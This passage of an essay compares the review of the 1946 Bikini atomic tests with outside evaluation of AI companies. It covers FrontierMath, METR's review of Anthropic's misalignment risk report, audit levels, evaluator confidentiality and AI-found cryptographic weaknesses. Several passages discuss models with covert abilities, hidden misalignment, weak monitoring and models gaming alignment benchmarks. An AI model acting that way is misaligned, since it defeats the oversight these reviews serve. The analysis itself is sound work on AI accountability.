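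Another senator, David Walsh, had much more effect with one letter. On 1 April he told the Secretary of the Navy that the Senate would be more willing to authorise the target ships if the Navy reconsidered how many it needed. Blandy presented a new survey eleven days later. Walsh was not an independent reviewer and did not claim to be one, but the Navy needed his colleagues' votes.

Nobody can say how well the Commission did at its main task of convincing the public. In a Gallup poll in early April, soon after Truman announced the Commission, 47% of Americans approved of continuing the test programme, 35% opposed it and 18% had no opinion. Without a similar poll from before the announcement, we cannot tell whether the Commission changed anyone's mind.

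### Six checks of independence

An organiser can get a harmless review without asking anyone to lie. It can appoint reviewers who already agree with it, or pay them enough that they want to be invited back. It can withhold the evidence that would trouble them or ask them a question with a comfortable answer. If the findings are still unwelcome, it can keep them secret, and if they come out anyway, it can ignore them. A reader who wants to know whether a review is independent should therefore find out:

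- who appoints the reviewers
- who pays them
- what access they have
- who sets the questions
- who controls publication
- whether the findings bind anyone

The Commission does fairly well on the question of who appoints the reviewers. Truman had approved the tests, but he had no evident wish for either service to win, and he was a better choice than Blandy to appoint the members. He included at least one open sceptic, Oppenheimer. Several members had interests of their own. Newell's shipyard depended on the Navy's belief in ships, while Searls worked for Secretary of State James Byrnes, who had told the cabinet in March that he would like the tests postponed or never held. The legislators on the Commission would later vote on the budgets of both services. These interests did not all favour the same result, and Truman probably could not have hoped for more from people who knew the subject.

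None of the members depended on Blandy for their income. They sat in Congress, held government posts, or ran companies or universities. At Bikini, however, they travelled and watched as guests of the task force. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Sen. Leverett Saltonstall Bikini Atoll Papers* include the senator's task force identification badge, and the society describes the Commission as part of the task force. That seems mistaken, since the Commission reported to the president, but a visitor to the lagoon might easily have thought the same.

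The members attended official briefings and inspected the ships, so they had much more information than the reporters had on the day of the explosion. But their first reports came out within ten days of each test, before engineers had analysed most of the measurements. The task force did not finish its full technical report until November. In his covering letter, Blandy listed the intended readers, starting with the Joint Chiefs and the military departments and ending with the president's Commission, "if they desire to see it".

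**Who sets the questions**

Truman invited observations, conclusions and recommendations, so the Commission was formally free to criticise almost anything. But the Joint Chiefs had already decided that the tests were about ships, and Truman had decided that they would take place. Oppenheimer objected privately to the choice of subject and left.

The White House controlled publication and promptly released the preliminary reports of both bodies, but the Joint Chiefs later kept the Board's final report secret for decades. Neither Truman nor the armed services had to follow the Commission's recommendations or even respond to them.

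Of the four checks, appointment and pay affect whether reviewers want to find fault, while access and the choice of questions affect whether they can. A reviewer who passes all four can still be useless to the public if nobody publishes the findings or has to act on them, and this was the Commission's greatest weakness.

### Why a panel appointed for appearances can be candid

A panel created for show can still report honestly, because the official has to fill it with people the public respects. They have reputations to lose and may refuse to sign a report that they expect later evidence to contradict. Once the official has announced the panel, reporters will ask what it found, which makes its findings harder to suppress.

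The 1946 record partly supports this. The Board published its warning that crews would have received lethal radiation while naval officers were still stressing how many ships were afloat. But the Board was the military's own body, so its warning shows that reviewers with little formal independence can be candid, not that civilians appointed by a president are. Oppenheimer's appointment gave him the chance to question admirals in person, and his objection must have been harder to dismiss because he was a member of Truman's panel.

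But Oppenheimer's letter was private, and Truman disregarded it. A member who resigns silently may do less for the public than one who stays and writes a dissent. If Oppenheimer had published his reasons when he resigned, readers could have weighed them before the Able test. The Federation of American Scientists made several of the same points that spring without any official appointment.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

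A dispute in the winter of 2024–25 showed how much funding and access can matter in an AI test. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, most of which it kept unpublished. The leading models then solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark on the same day. In January 2025 it said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

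No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer that has the questions can gain an advantage without training on them, for example by choosing the settings that work best on them. The larger problem was that outsiders had treated the benchmark as neutral when one of the developers it tested had paid for it. A funder can reasonably commission a hard test, and few others would have paid for this one, but readers needed to know about the arrangement when they first saw the score.

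Epoch AI then disclosed the funding and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025 it ran its own test of the publicly released o3, which scored about 10%. This result does not show that the earlier figure was false. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better software around the model, the set of problems had changed, and the released model was a different version. When Epoch AI later added 50 harder problems, again with OpenAI's funding, it withheld 20 of them from the company.

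With FrontierMath, the developer had too much access to the test, whereas the usual worry is that an evaluator has too little access to the model. A panel at Bikini could not have had the FrontierMath problem, because a battleship, unlike an AI model, cannot be trained on a test beforehand.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own models. One section covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from the kinds of misalignment that might exist. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. The report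 also has a section in which Claude, the model family under assessment, reviews the assessment. Claude would fail nearly all of the six checks, though it might still notice a bad argument.

METR published an outside opinion on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its alignment training, which is meant to give models acceptable aims.

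A model that cannot carry out a long plan without getting caught is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable, whereas a proven alignment method might also work for the next model. So although Anthropic and METR reached the same verdict on July's models, a reader who accepts METR's reasons should expect that verdict to hold for less time.

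The reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method often produces the same finding when the risk is high. Suppose, for illustration, that a method finds low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought high and low risk equally likely would, after a finding of low risk, be only about 61% sure that the risk was low (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)).

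METR's access to Anthropic's internal version of the report affected one of its findings. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public version would probably have judged the monitoring more favourably.

METR's position in October was mixed on the six checks. Anthropic chose the reviewer and wrote the argument under review. METR is a non-profit that raises money from donors, and it could answer Anthropic's argument however it liked. Its access was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic did not have to act on the findings.

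They could still influence it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. METR then published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Nothing in the record of Crossroads suggests that the Commission got the Navy to rewrite an argument.

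### Evaluators inside the company

Five days before the October review came out, Anthropic announced much closer access for METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything, since some details would help criminals or competitors. The company would therefore let outsiders see the details and publish their reasoned conclusions. It requires an evaluator to have expertise and own no shares in the company it evaluates. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

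EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes how six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. She may have an interest in the matter, because Anthropic was discussing a similar role with her company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could no longer veto METR's conclusions, although it could still redact confidential details.

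The new arrangement soon produced a disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models had been low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The evidence in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), often had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them.

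In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared METR's arrangement with the company to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that METR is too close to the people it reviews. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

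The objection about authority is right, and it undoes the comparison with banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The social ties are also a fair concern, and the six checks would miss them unless the reader asked about friendships as well as money. Gyges is less convincing in treating those ties as decisive. METR has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, at a time when Anthropic could have vetoed them. That makes it hard to believe the charge that METR's presence amounts to an attempt to evade oversight. It does not prove that METR always says what it thinks, because a reviewer who fears losing access might soften only the worst conclusions, and outsiders would never see the harsher draft.

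### Levels of assurance

Readers can easily mistake a two-week review of one document for a thorough inspection, since both end in a published verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such reviews. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion and is not a safety grade. An auditor could, for example, reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are terrible.

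| Level | Length | What the auditor works with | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Possible already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of important systems, records of computing use, safety documents, past incidents and interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
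| 3, high | Several years | Full access to the internals of all models, extensive monitoring and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Not yet feasible |

The lower levels can catch honest mistakes but will often miss deception. Only at the fourth level could an auditor rule out important deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues compare that level to treaty verification. They recommend the first level as a minimum for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

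They want auditors to examine whole companies because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might establish that a company's best-known product is well controlled but never see an internal version with fewer restrictions. A finding can also go out of date within days if the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter. Even a model that refuses every harmful request in a single conversation may help with a harmful project split across many.

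METR's October review does not fit the scale neatly. It covered a broad question about the company's risk, but the reviewers did not test a model themselves, and even the first level requires such testing. The work with employee-like access looks closer to the second level.

Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards that match several of the six checks. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard contracts so that companies could not pick the auditor with the friendliest terms. A new body, which they call an "auditor of auditors", could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. Payment is the hardest part, since the company under audit usually pays, and they call for urgent work on alternatives but do not choose one. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might do such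 audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, though they may well be right.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but AI companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Models may score well on alignment benchmarks only because they learned in training to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks that outside reviewers have a valuable role, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science.

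If she is right, a reviewer could pass all six checks and still have no agreed standard to apply. The Federation of American Scientists had the same problem at Bikini, where it proposed a way to judge the tests but neither service had accepted it. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's risk was low was a judgement by informed people. Other informed people might have judged differently, but they could challenge the conclusion properly only if they could see the evidence.

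## Who decides which results are published

The Manhattan Project's historians called Crossroads "the most publicly advertised secret test ever conducted", according to the National Security Archive. The organisers let the public watch the event but kept most of the measurements secret.

| Subject | Open to the public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb | Its general type, and the time and place of each explosion | Its design, production and explosive power |
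| Damage to ships | Photographs, reporters' tours, and general grades such as "heavy" or "negligible" | Measurements that related damage to distance |
| Radioactivity | The Evaluation Board's warning that the central ships were still unsafe four days after Baker | Reports on how badly the clean-up was going |
| Reviews | The first reports of the Board and of Truman's Commission | The task force's technical report and the Board's final report |

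The government did not clear Joint Task Force One's technical report for public release until 1982. The pictorial record of 1946 was a poor substitute. The task force's commander admitted in the record's opening message that the photographs "no more than hint" at the data on ships and equipment.

On 3 July 1946 the French newspaper *L'Aube* asked whether American censorship was hiding a failure or guarding a secret. The newspaper may have been wrong about the censorship, since a member of the press staff said that reporters could write about whatever they saw. But the question was a good one, because outsiders cannot tell which of these motives a government has when it withholds a measurement.

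### The Evaluation Board's conclusions

In February 1946 the Joint Chiefs told their Evaluation Board to write a short public report after each explosion and a longer final report for the Joint Chiefs themselves. They asked the Board to comment on strategy as well as damage and to rely exclusively on its own judgement. The Board held its last meeting on 24 June 1947, almost a year after the tests. Much of the final report's text survives in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947), a top-secret paper dated 29 December.

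The Board thought that atomic bombs, in large enough numbers, could destroy a country's society as well as its armed forces, and that combined with germ weapons they could depopulate vast areas of the earth. It believed the danger would be removed only by abolishing war and putting such weapons under international control. Until then, it wanted the United States to keep making bombs and to test them periodically.

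The most contentious part concerned surprise attack. No specific defence against the bomb existed, and a country that struck first with many bombs might defeat a stronger one. The Board therefore proposed that Congress define in advance what counted as the beginning of an atomic attack. Readying atomic weapons for use would count, and making and storing the material for them might also count in some circumstances. The president, after consulting the Cabinet, would then have a duty to strike before the enemy did.

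The Board left Congress to decide whether to publish these definitions. Keeping them secret would have been dangerous, because a country that did not know which actions would provoke an attack could not take care to avoid them.

The Board also used Baker's results to describe the same kind of explosion beside a port city. A radioactive mist would settle over irregular areas with no visible edges, so no survivor could be sure of having escaped a fatal dose. Rescuers would risk their lives by entering before anyone had mapped the contamination, and refugees might carry it away on their clothes. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a Board member, showed a draft to a colleague, who said, "It scared the hell out of me."

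The Board's findings about ships were milder. It saw no need for radical changes in naval design and thought ships under way would rarely be suitable targets. Oppenheimer had told Truman much the same before the tests.

### What the government cut, and why

The Board's instructions required it to classify the full report top secret. The Board also prepared a shorter version for the public, leaving out some paragraphs "in the national interest". The Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme in January 1947, then reviewed the shorter version.

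A memorandum of 4 August, *Final Report of the JCS Evaluation Board for Operation CROSSROADS* (1947), lists the cuts that the Commission's Division of Military Application wanted. Each concerned either classified technical details or the long-range detection of foreign atomic explosions. Both were reasonable to protect. A rival that knew how the United States detected explosions could try to hide its own.

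The division was less sure about some figures in the final report, which it thought might fall under the Atomic Energy Act's restrictions. Earlier reports had graded the damage in general terms, but the final one matched damage to distance precisely and gave the area that a lethal mist would cover. These figures could have helped an enemy plan an attack or a city prepare for one.

A day later, in *Final Report J.C.S. Evaluation Board for Operation Crossroads* (1947), Edward Trapnell told the five commissioners that publication would "have heavy impact". One was Lewis Strauss, who had proposed the naval test in 1945. Trapnell passed on a recommendation that the Joint Chiefs re-examine the data on the bomb's effects. If some of the data had no military significance, the Commission would lift its restriction. He also suggested releasing the Board's more general observations separately from those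 about the tests.

The Joint Chiefs made further cuts for military security and sent the result to Karl Compton, the Board's chairman, in November. Compton approved the cuts on 18 December, although he found some of them hard to understand because officially cleared publications already contained the same facts. He allowed that an official report might draw unwelcome attention to those facts, but it is hard to see what secret was protected by cutting them.

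The proposals for striking first were a political matter. The Joint Chiefs bracketed them, said the proposals were outside their responsibility, and left the decision to Truman. The National Security Archive says the Chiefs wanted to remove these passages, but in their paper the Chiefs asked only that the president consider them.

If Truman did remove them, Compton wanted a matching change elsewhere. The Board had written that the United States should overwhelm an enemy who "prepares an attack", and the public version would say "attacks" instead. This would have turned a recommendation to strike first into a recommendation to retaliate, though the Board thought retaliation might come too late. Compton also wanted the introductory note to say that some deletions had come from a higher authority. Readers would have known that something was missing, but not that the Board had recommended striking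 first.

By 29 December the Joint Chiefs considered the edited report suitable for release from a military point of view, but the government did not publish it. Senior officials in the State and Defense Departments objected to a detailed public discussion of atomic warfare and its effects, and the National Security Archive judges that revealing the arguments for preventive war was diplomatically impossible. The report stayed secret until 1975.

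Embarrassment alone probably doesn't explain the decision to withhold the report. The editors had left in the awkward fact that Able exploded close to only four target vessels instead of the planned ten. The Soviet government might also have taken an official proposal to attack countries preparing atomic weapons as a threat. But Truman could have removed the bracketed passages for that reason and released the rest. The Commission and the Joint Chiefs had already cut what they considered technical or military secrets, and the public still did not get the Board's account of what a contaminated city would be like.

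Before accepting their appointments, Compton and his vice-chairman, Bradley Dewey, had reached an understanding with James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, that they could comment publicly on anything related to the tests except military secrets. In his December letter, Compton told the Joint Chiefs that the members did not consider the top-secret stamp binding on their opinions about public policy. He added that Dewey intended to speak publicly about surprise attack soon. The understanding allowed the two men to give their own views but did not cover publication of the Board's joint report.

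### *No Place to Hide* and Operation Sandstone

The public learned much more about the contamination from David Bradley, whom American Heritage's *big bang bikini* describes as a young Army doctor on one of the radiological teams. His book *No Place to Hide*, written as a diary, was published in 1948 and became a bestseller. It describes how he and the other monitors carried radiation counters across ships that looked almost undamaged, and how the counters still registered dangerous levels after crews scrubbed the decks. Bradley concluded that there was no real defence against atomic weapons and no satisfactory way to remove the contamination they caused.

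Newspaper readers who had seen the Board's early warning about the central ships could have thought the contamination was a temporary problem. Bradley later explained that washing the ships did not solve it, a fact that officials had treated as secret at the time. Colonel Betts, the Manhattan Project observer, classified one of his memoranda from Bikini as secret because contamination was the "toughest part of test Baker".

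The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) calls Crossroads the first radiological disaster to show the public the danger of local fallout. Bradley probably deserves much of the credit. He revealed nothing about how to build a bomb, and readers did not need exact measurements to understand the danger of a ship that nobody could clean. But the public got his account only because he happened to keep a diary, write well and want to publish, and even he could describe only what he had seen.

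By the time the book came out, the government had become much more secretive about testing. *Background of Operation Sandstone* sets out the policy for the next series, which ended on 15 May 1948. The Atomic Energy Commission classified each test's target date as top secret, and the site and general timing as secret. It did not classify the fact that it would hold routine tests or was setting up a proving ground in the Pacific, which it announced to Congress in July 1947.

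The public therefore knew there would be tests, but not when or exactly where. Sandstone had a better reason for secrecy than Crossroads, because it was meant to test new weapons. Wellerstein thinks Crossroads was probably the most public test series any nuclear power has ever conducted.

### What AI evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators of AI models also work under confidentiality rules. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes illustrative excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with evaluators, though other agreements may differ. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy.

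One excerpt lets evaluators use their work in research and academic publications if the use is not commercial, it discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing. Confidential information includes the output of any unreleased OpenAI model and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using one. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, that finding therefore counts as OpenAI's confidential information.

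Releasing the model removes only part of this restriction, because the definition also covers unreleased versions and snapshots. OpenAI may never release the early or unguarded version that an evaluator tested, so the evaluator would still need permission to publish those results after the finished product went on sale. Another, somewhat looser excerpt exempts results obtained from the public version, and most of its other confidentiality obligations expire after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

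OpenAI has good reasons to see a draft. A short evaluation may contain mistakes that the company's staff can easily correct, and a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help someone get around it before OpenAI fixes it. The company also cites published work by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular as evidence that its review does not stop publication. It offers to pay evaluators, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

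But the first excerpt does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval. If it refused, the public might never know that the evaluation had taken place. Readers of the published reports can't tell how many others went unpublished or whether those were less favourable. A company can also let a conclusion be published while withholding the support for it, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the evidence behind METR's November review.

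Compton and Dewey had a better arrangement in one respect, because they did not need anyone's approval to express an opinion, though they had agreed to protect military secrets. An AI testing contract could similarly let the company remove specified kinds of secrets and correct factual errors, but not block publication of the rest. OpenAI came close to this openness when it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating what criminals could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

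### Anthropic's lattice results

In late 2026 AI companies also had to decide how much to publish about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Anthropic had already published two such findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

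Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack, as the cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explained. Anyone with the code can run the attack against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours and see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed, which nobody can confirm just by running the attack. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts often still have to check that the theorem expresses the intended claim.

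The November results concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about these grids are so hard that cryptographers use them to protect data against future quantum computers. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. This structure makes the standards more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

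Anthropic showed its results to several cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later their organisation, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. When the number of structured components stays fixed and each has size *n*, its running time grows roughly as

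n^(O(log n))

This grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. As a rough illustration, the simplest case, n^(log₂ n), rises from 2^64 to 2^81 when n doubles from 256 to 512, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512. Making the components larger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

These illustrative numbers are far below the computation needed to attack the standards, because the simple formula leaves out very large factors. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks would need vastly less computation, and even those are far from practical. The standards also increase security by adding components rather than enlarging each one, so the new result does not apply directly to how they scale.

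The group expected the attack to improve soon. It still recommended moving to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, because delay would leave people relying on older systems that a quantum computer could break much more easily.

The public learned something from the outside assessment that it could not have learned from a correct proof alone. A reader who knew only that an AI had found a much faster attack on the mathematics behind the new standards might have stopped using the standards. People who understood both the proof and the standards could explain why that would be a mistake.

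CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems they had tried to attack without success, and how much effort they had put into each. The effort matters because a failed attack is informative only if someone tried hard. Anthropic had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on those without the extra structure. CIRG took this, together with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure.

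### A weakness without a name

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed much less about another discovery. In a joint statement, they said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. They did not affect the new American standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when".

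In 2026 the companies announced their main conclusion but withheld the technical part, whereas in 1947 the government removed the technical secrets from the Board's report and then withheld its conclusions too.

The case for doing so depends on how long it takes to repair cryptography. A company can often fix a software bug with an update, but replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years. Criminals and foreign governments could have started work on the attack at once if the companies had published it, but many organisations would have seen no reason to hurry if the companies had said nothing.

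An organisation can also act without knowing which algorithm is weak, because the advice is to move to the new standards whichever one it is. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. A rushed migration is expensive, so this is some evidence that the companies take the weaknesses seriously.

They also defended looking for such weaknesses. People come to trust cryptographic systems that have survived attempts to break them, and stopping legitimate research would not stop an adversary from finding the same flaws. These are good arguments for doing the research, but they do not settle how much of it to publish.

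The main objection is that people can easily misread a vague warning and have trouble acting on it. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (Johnson, 2026) described a "messy and confusing" process in which people filled the gaps with increasingly dire speculation. Some feared that RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, both very widely used, was badly compromised or broken. Others thought that banks might be days or weeks from danger. Neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the discoveries merely weakened an assumption or broke a system completely, which would help a bank with hundreds of systems decide which to replace first.

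The government issued two notices on 2 December that seemed to conflict. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one, while three federal bodies, including the same agency, said in the other that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, since a serious weakness can take years to exploit, but readers had no evidence to judge by. Bitcoin, whose signatures depend on elliptic curves, rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time of the joint statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether the flaws affected elliptic curves.

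The announcement also helped attackers. A team that might have given up now knows there is something an AI model can find. The Franck Report made a similar point about demonstrating the bomb. Silence would have left attackers less certain, but probably not for long once officials had begun urging everyone to change their encryption.

Outsiders cannot check some of the companies' claims without the details the companies withheld. For example, the companies said they reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly", but they did not publish the dates. Officials who have seen the evidence can vouch for it, which is much better than relying on the companies alone. But the officials also helped decide what the companies would disclose, so they were not independent of the announcement.

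Outsiders could confirm more without learning the method. One could create a new secret key, give the company only the matching public key, and see whether the company can recover the secret key. Success would prove that the attack works. The outsider would have to be trusted with knowing which algorithm was weak, and the test would be straightforward only for a complete break. If the attack still needs too much computation to run on full-size keys, the company would have to demonstrate it on smaller ones, and experts would have to judge how the computation grows with key size.

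The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their findings now and the findings themselves later. The fingerprint is a short string, calculated from the full document, that reveals almost nothing about its contents. When the document came out, readers could recalculate the string to confirm that the text hadn't changed since the fingerprint appeared.

That would work only if the companies eventually published the document, and their statement gave no date for publication. The danger will fall as organisations move to the new standards, but an attacker who copied encrypted messages before then could still use the method to read them.

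## Whether a public test can prevent harm

Publicizing a danger does not oblige anyone to remove it. Someone with the authority to stop the work must be willing to do so. Neither the scientists who predicted the contamination from Baker nor the reporters who watched the explosion had that authority. Admiral Blandy could stop the clean-up, but his radiation adviser needed a week to persuade him to do it.

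### The warnings before Baker

When the Navy began discussing an underwater explosion in the autumn of 1945, weapons experts in the Manhattan Project advised against it because of "so many major hazards". In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, they predicted that about half of the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, would end up in the sea near the explosion. They also predicted that spray would contaminate a large area and that the water would contaminate the ships through their hulls.

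Henry Newson, a group leader at Los Alamos, sent a second warning to the laboratory's director that December. He wrote that the water near a surface explosion would be "a witch's brew", and that the same would be true to a lesser extent of the other tests. He thought there would probably be enough plutonium near the surface to poison the entire American armed forces at their wartime peak. That comparison describes how toxic plutonium is inside the body, not how many people the test was likely to harm, but it should have alerted anyone planning to send sailors back into the lagoon.

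The planners knew that a column of radioactive water would rise and fall, but they paid more attention to what the underwater shock would do to hulls. Their early calculations put the column at 12,000 to 20,000 feet, high enough to spread the radioactivity thinly over a wide area. The task force's Radiological Safety Section warned that conditions would be "extremely serious" if the column rose no higher than 10,000 feet. On 19 June, five weeks before Baker, Penney wrote that the method behind the high figures was flawed. His own estimate was about 8,000 feet, within the range the section had warned about. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the task force ignored his memo.

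The task force kept its crews at a safe distance from the explosion and sent unmanned boats into the lagoon first. But it had no plan for cleaning a contaminated fleet, as the Navy later admitted in its report on the clean-up. It also failed to enforce one of its simpler rules. In April its radiation safety officer had advised ships not to run their distilling plants, which make fresh water from seawater, in a contaminated lagoon. Some ran them anyway and contaminated the equipment, though investigators later found no evidence that the drinking water was affected.

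Baker went ahead partly because the people who objected could only advise. In January, Truman had approved a plan with two underwater explosions, and the Navy wanted to know what such an explosion would do to its ships. That was reasonable, since an enemy might one day attack a harbour in the same way, but it doesn't explain why the Navy made no plan for the result its advisers had described.

Early in 1946, a Navy publicist reviewed the criticism and found that some people already feared radiation would harm the crews. But months of public argument did not bring out the specific warnings, which were in internal memoranda. A senator who had seen Penney's estimate beside the 10,000-foot danger line could have challenged Blandy about them.

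### How Baker contaminated the fleet

Able's cloud carried most of the radioactive material high into the atmosphere and away from the ships. In Baker, the hot gas burst through the surface of the lagoon and threw up a column of water about 2,200 feet across. About two million tons of water, mixed with radioactive coral and sand from the bottom, then fell back into the lagoon. As the column collapsed, it pushed out a bank of mist roughly 1,000 feet high, which rolled across the target fleet and coated it. The Navy found contaminated vessels more than 4,000 yards from the explosion.

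Nobody was aboard the target ships during the test, so nobody received the highest radiation doses. *Personnel Radiation Exposure Estimates Should Be Improved*, a report by the General Accounting Office (1985), which audits the government for Congress, cites an official estimate that sailors on deck within 700 yards would have received a lethal dose in a minute or less. Those within 1,700 yards would have received one in seven minutes, and those within 2,500 yards in three hours.

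The danger to people began when they went back after the explosion. In the first week, about 3,400 men had jobs that could have contaminated them, such as collecting animals and instruments from the target ships. The earliest order the auditors found requiring men to shower or change clothes afterwards is dated six days after the blast.

The full clean-up started on 1 August. Nearly 2,000 sailors a day boarded the ships to scrape and scrub them with brushes, soap and lye, while tugs hosed them down with radioactive lagoon water. The first washing usually removed about half the radioactivity, and later washings removed very little, because the rest had lodged in rust, paint, rope, wooden decks and crevices. The only methods that worked were sandblasting the metal bare, cleaning brass and copper with acid, and tearing out the wood and rope.

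Washing the ships did not reduce radiation nearly enough for crews to live aboard. The task force limited each person's gamma exposure to 0.1 roentgen (a unit of radiation exposure) a day. On the battleship *New York* and the cruiser *Pensacola*, essential workers could spend no more than half an hour below decks. If the daily limit set that half-hour, the men were receiving about 0.2 roentgen an hour. For a crew to live aboard around the clock, that rate would have had to fall to about one forty-eighth of its level, and a good first wash only halved it.

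Gamma rays pass through walls and bodies, so the monitors could measure them with Geiger counters and with film badges, which contain film that darkens when radiation strikes it. Plutonium mostly gives off alpha particles, which travel only a few inches in air and cannot get through unbroken skin or into an ordinary Geiger counter. They do harm when someone inhales or swallows the plutonium. Only one type of instrument at Bikini could in principle have measured plutonium, and humidity and rough handling disabled it, so technicians had to take samples of paint, wood and metal and analyse them in a laboratory.

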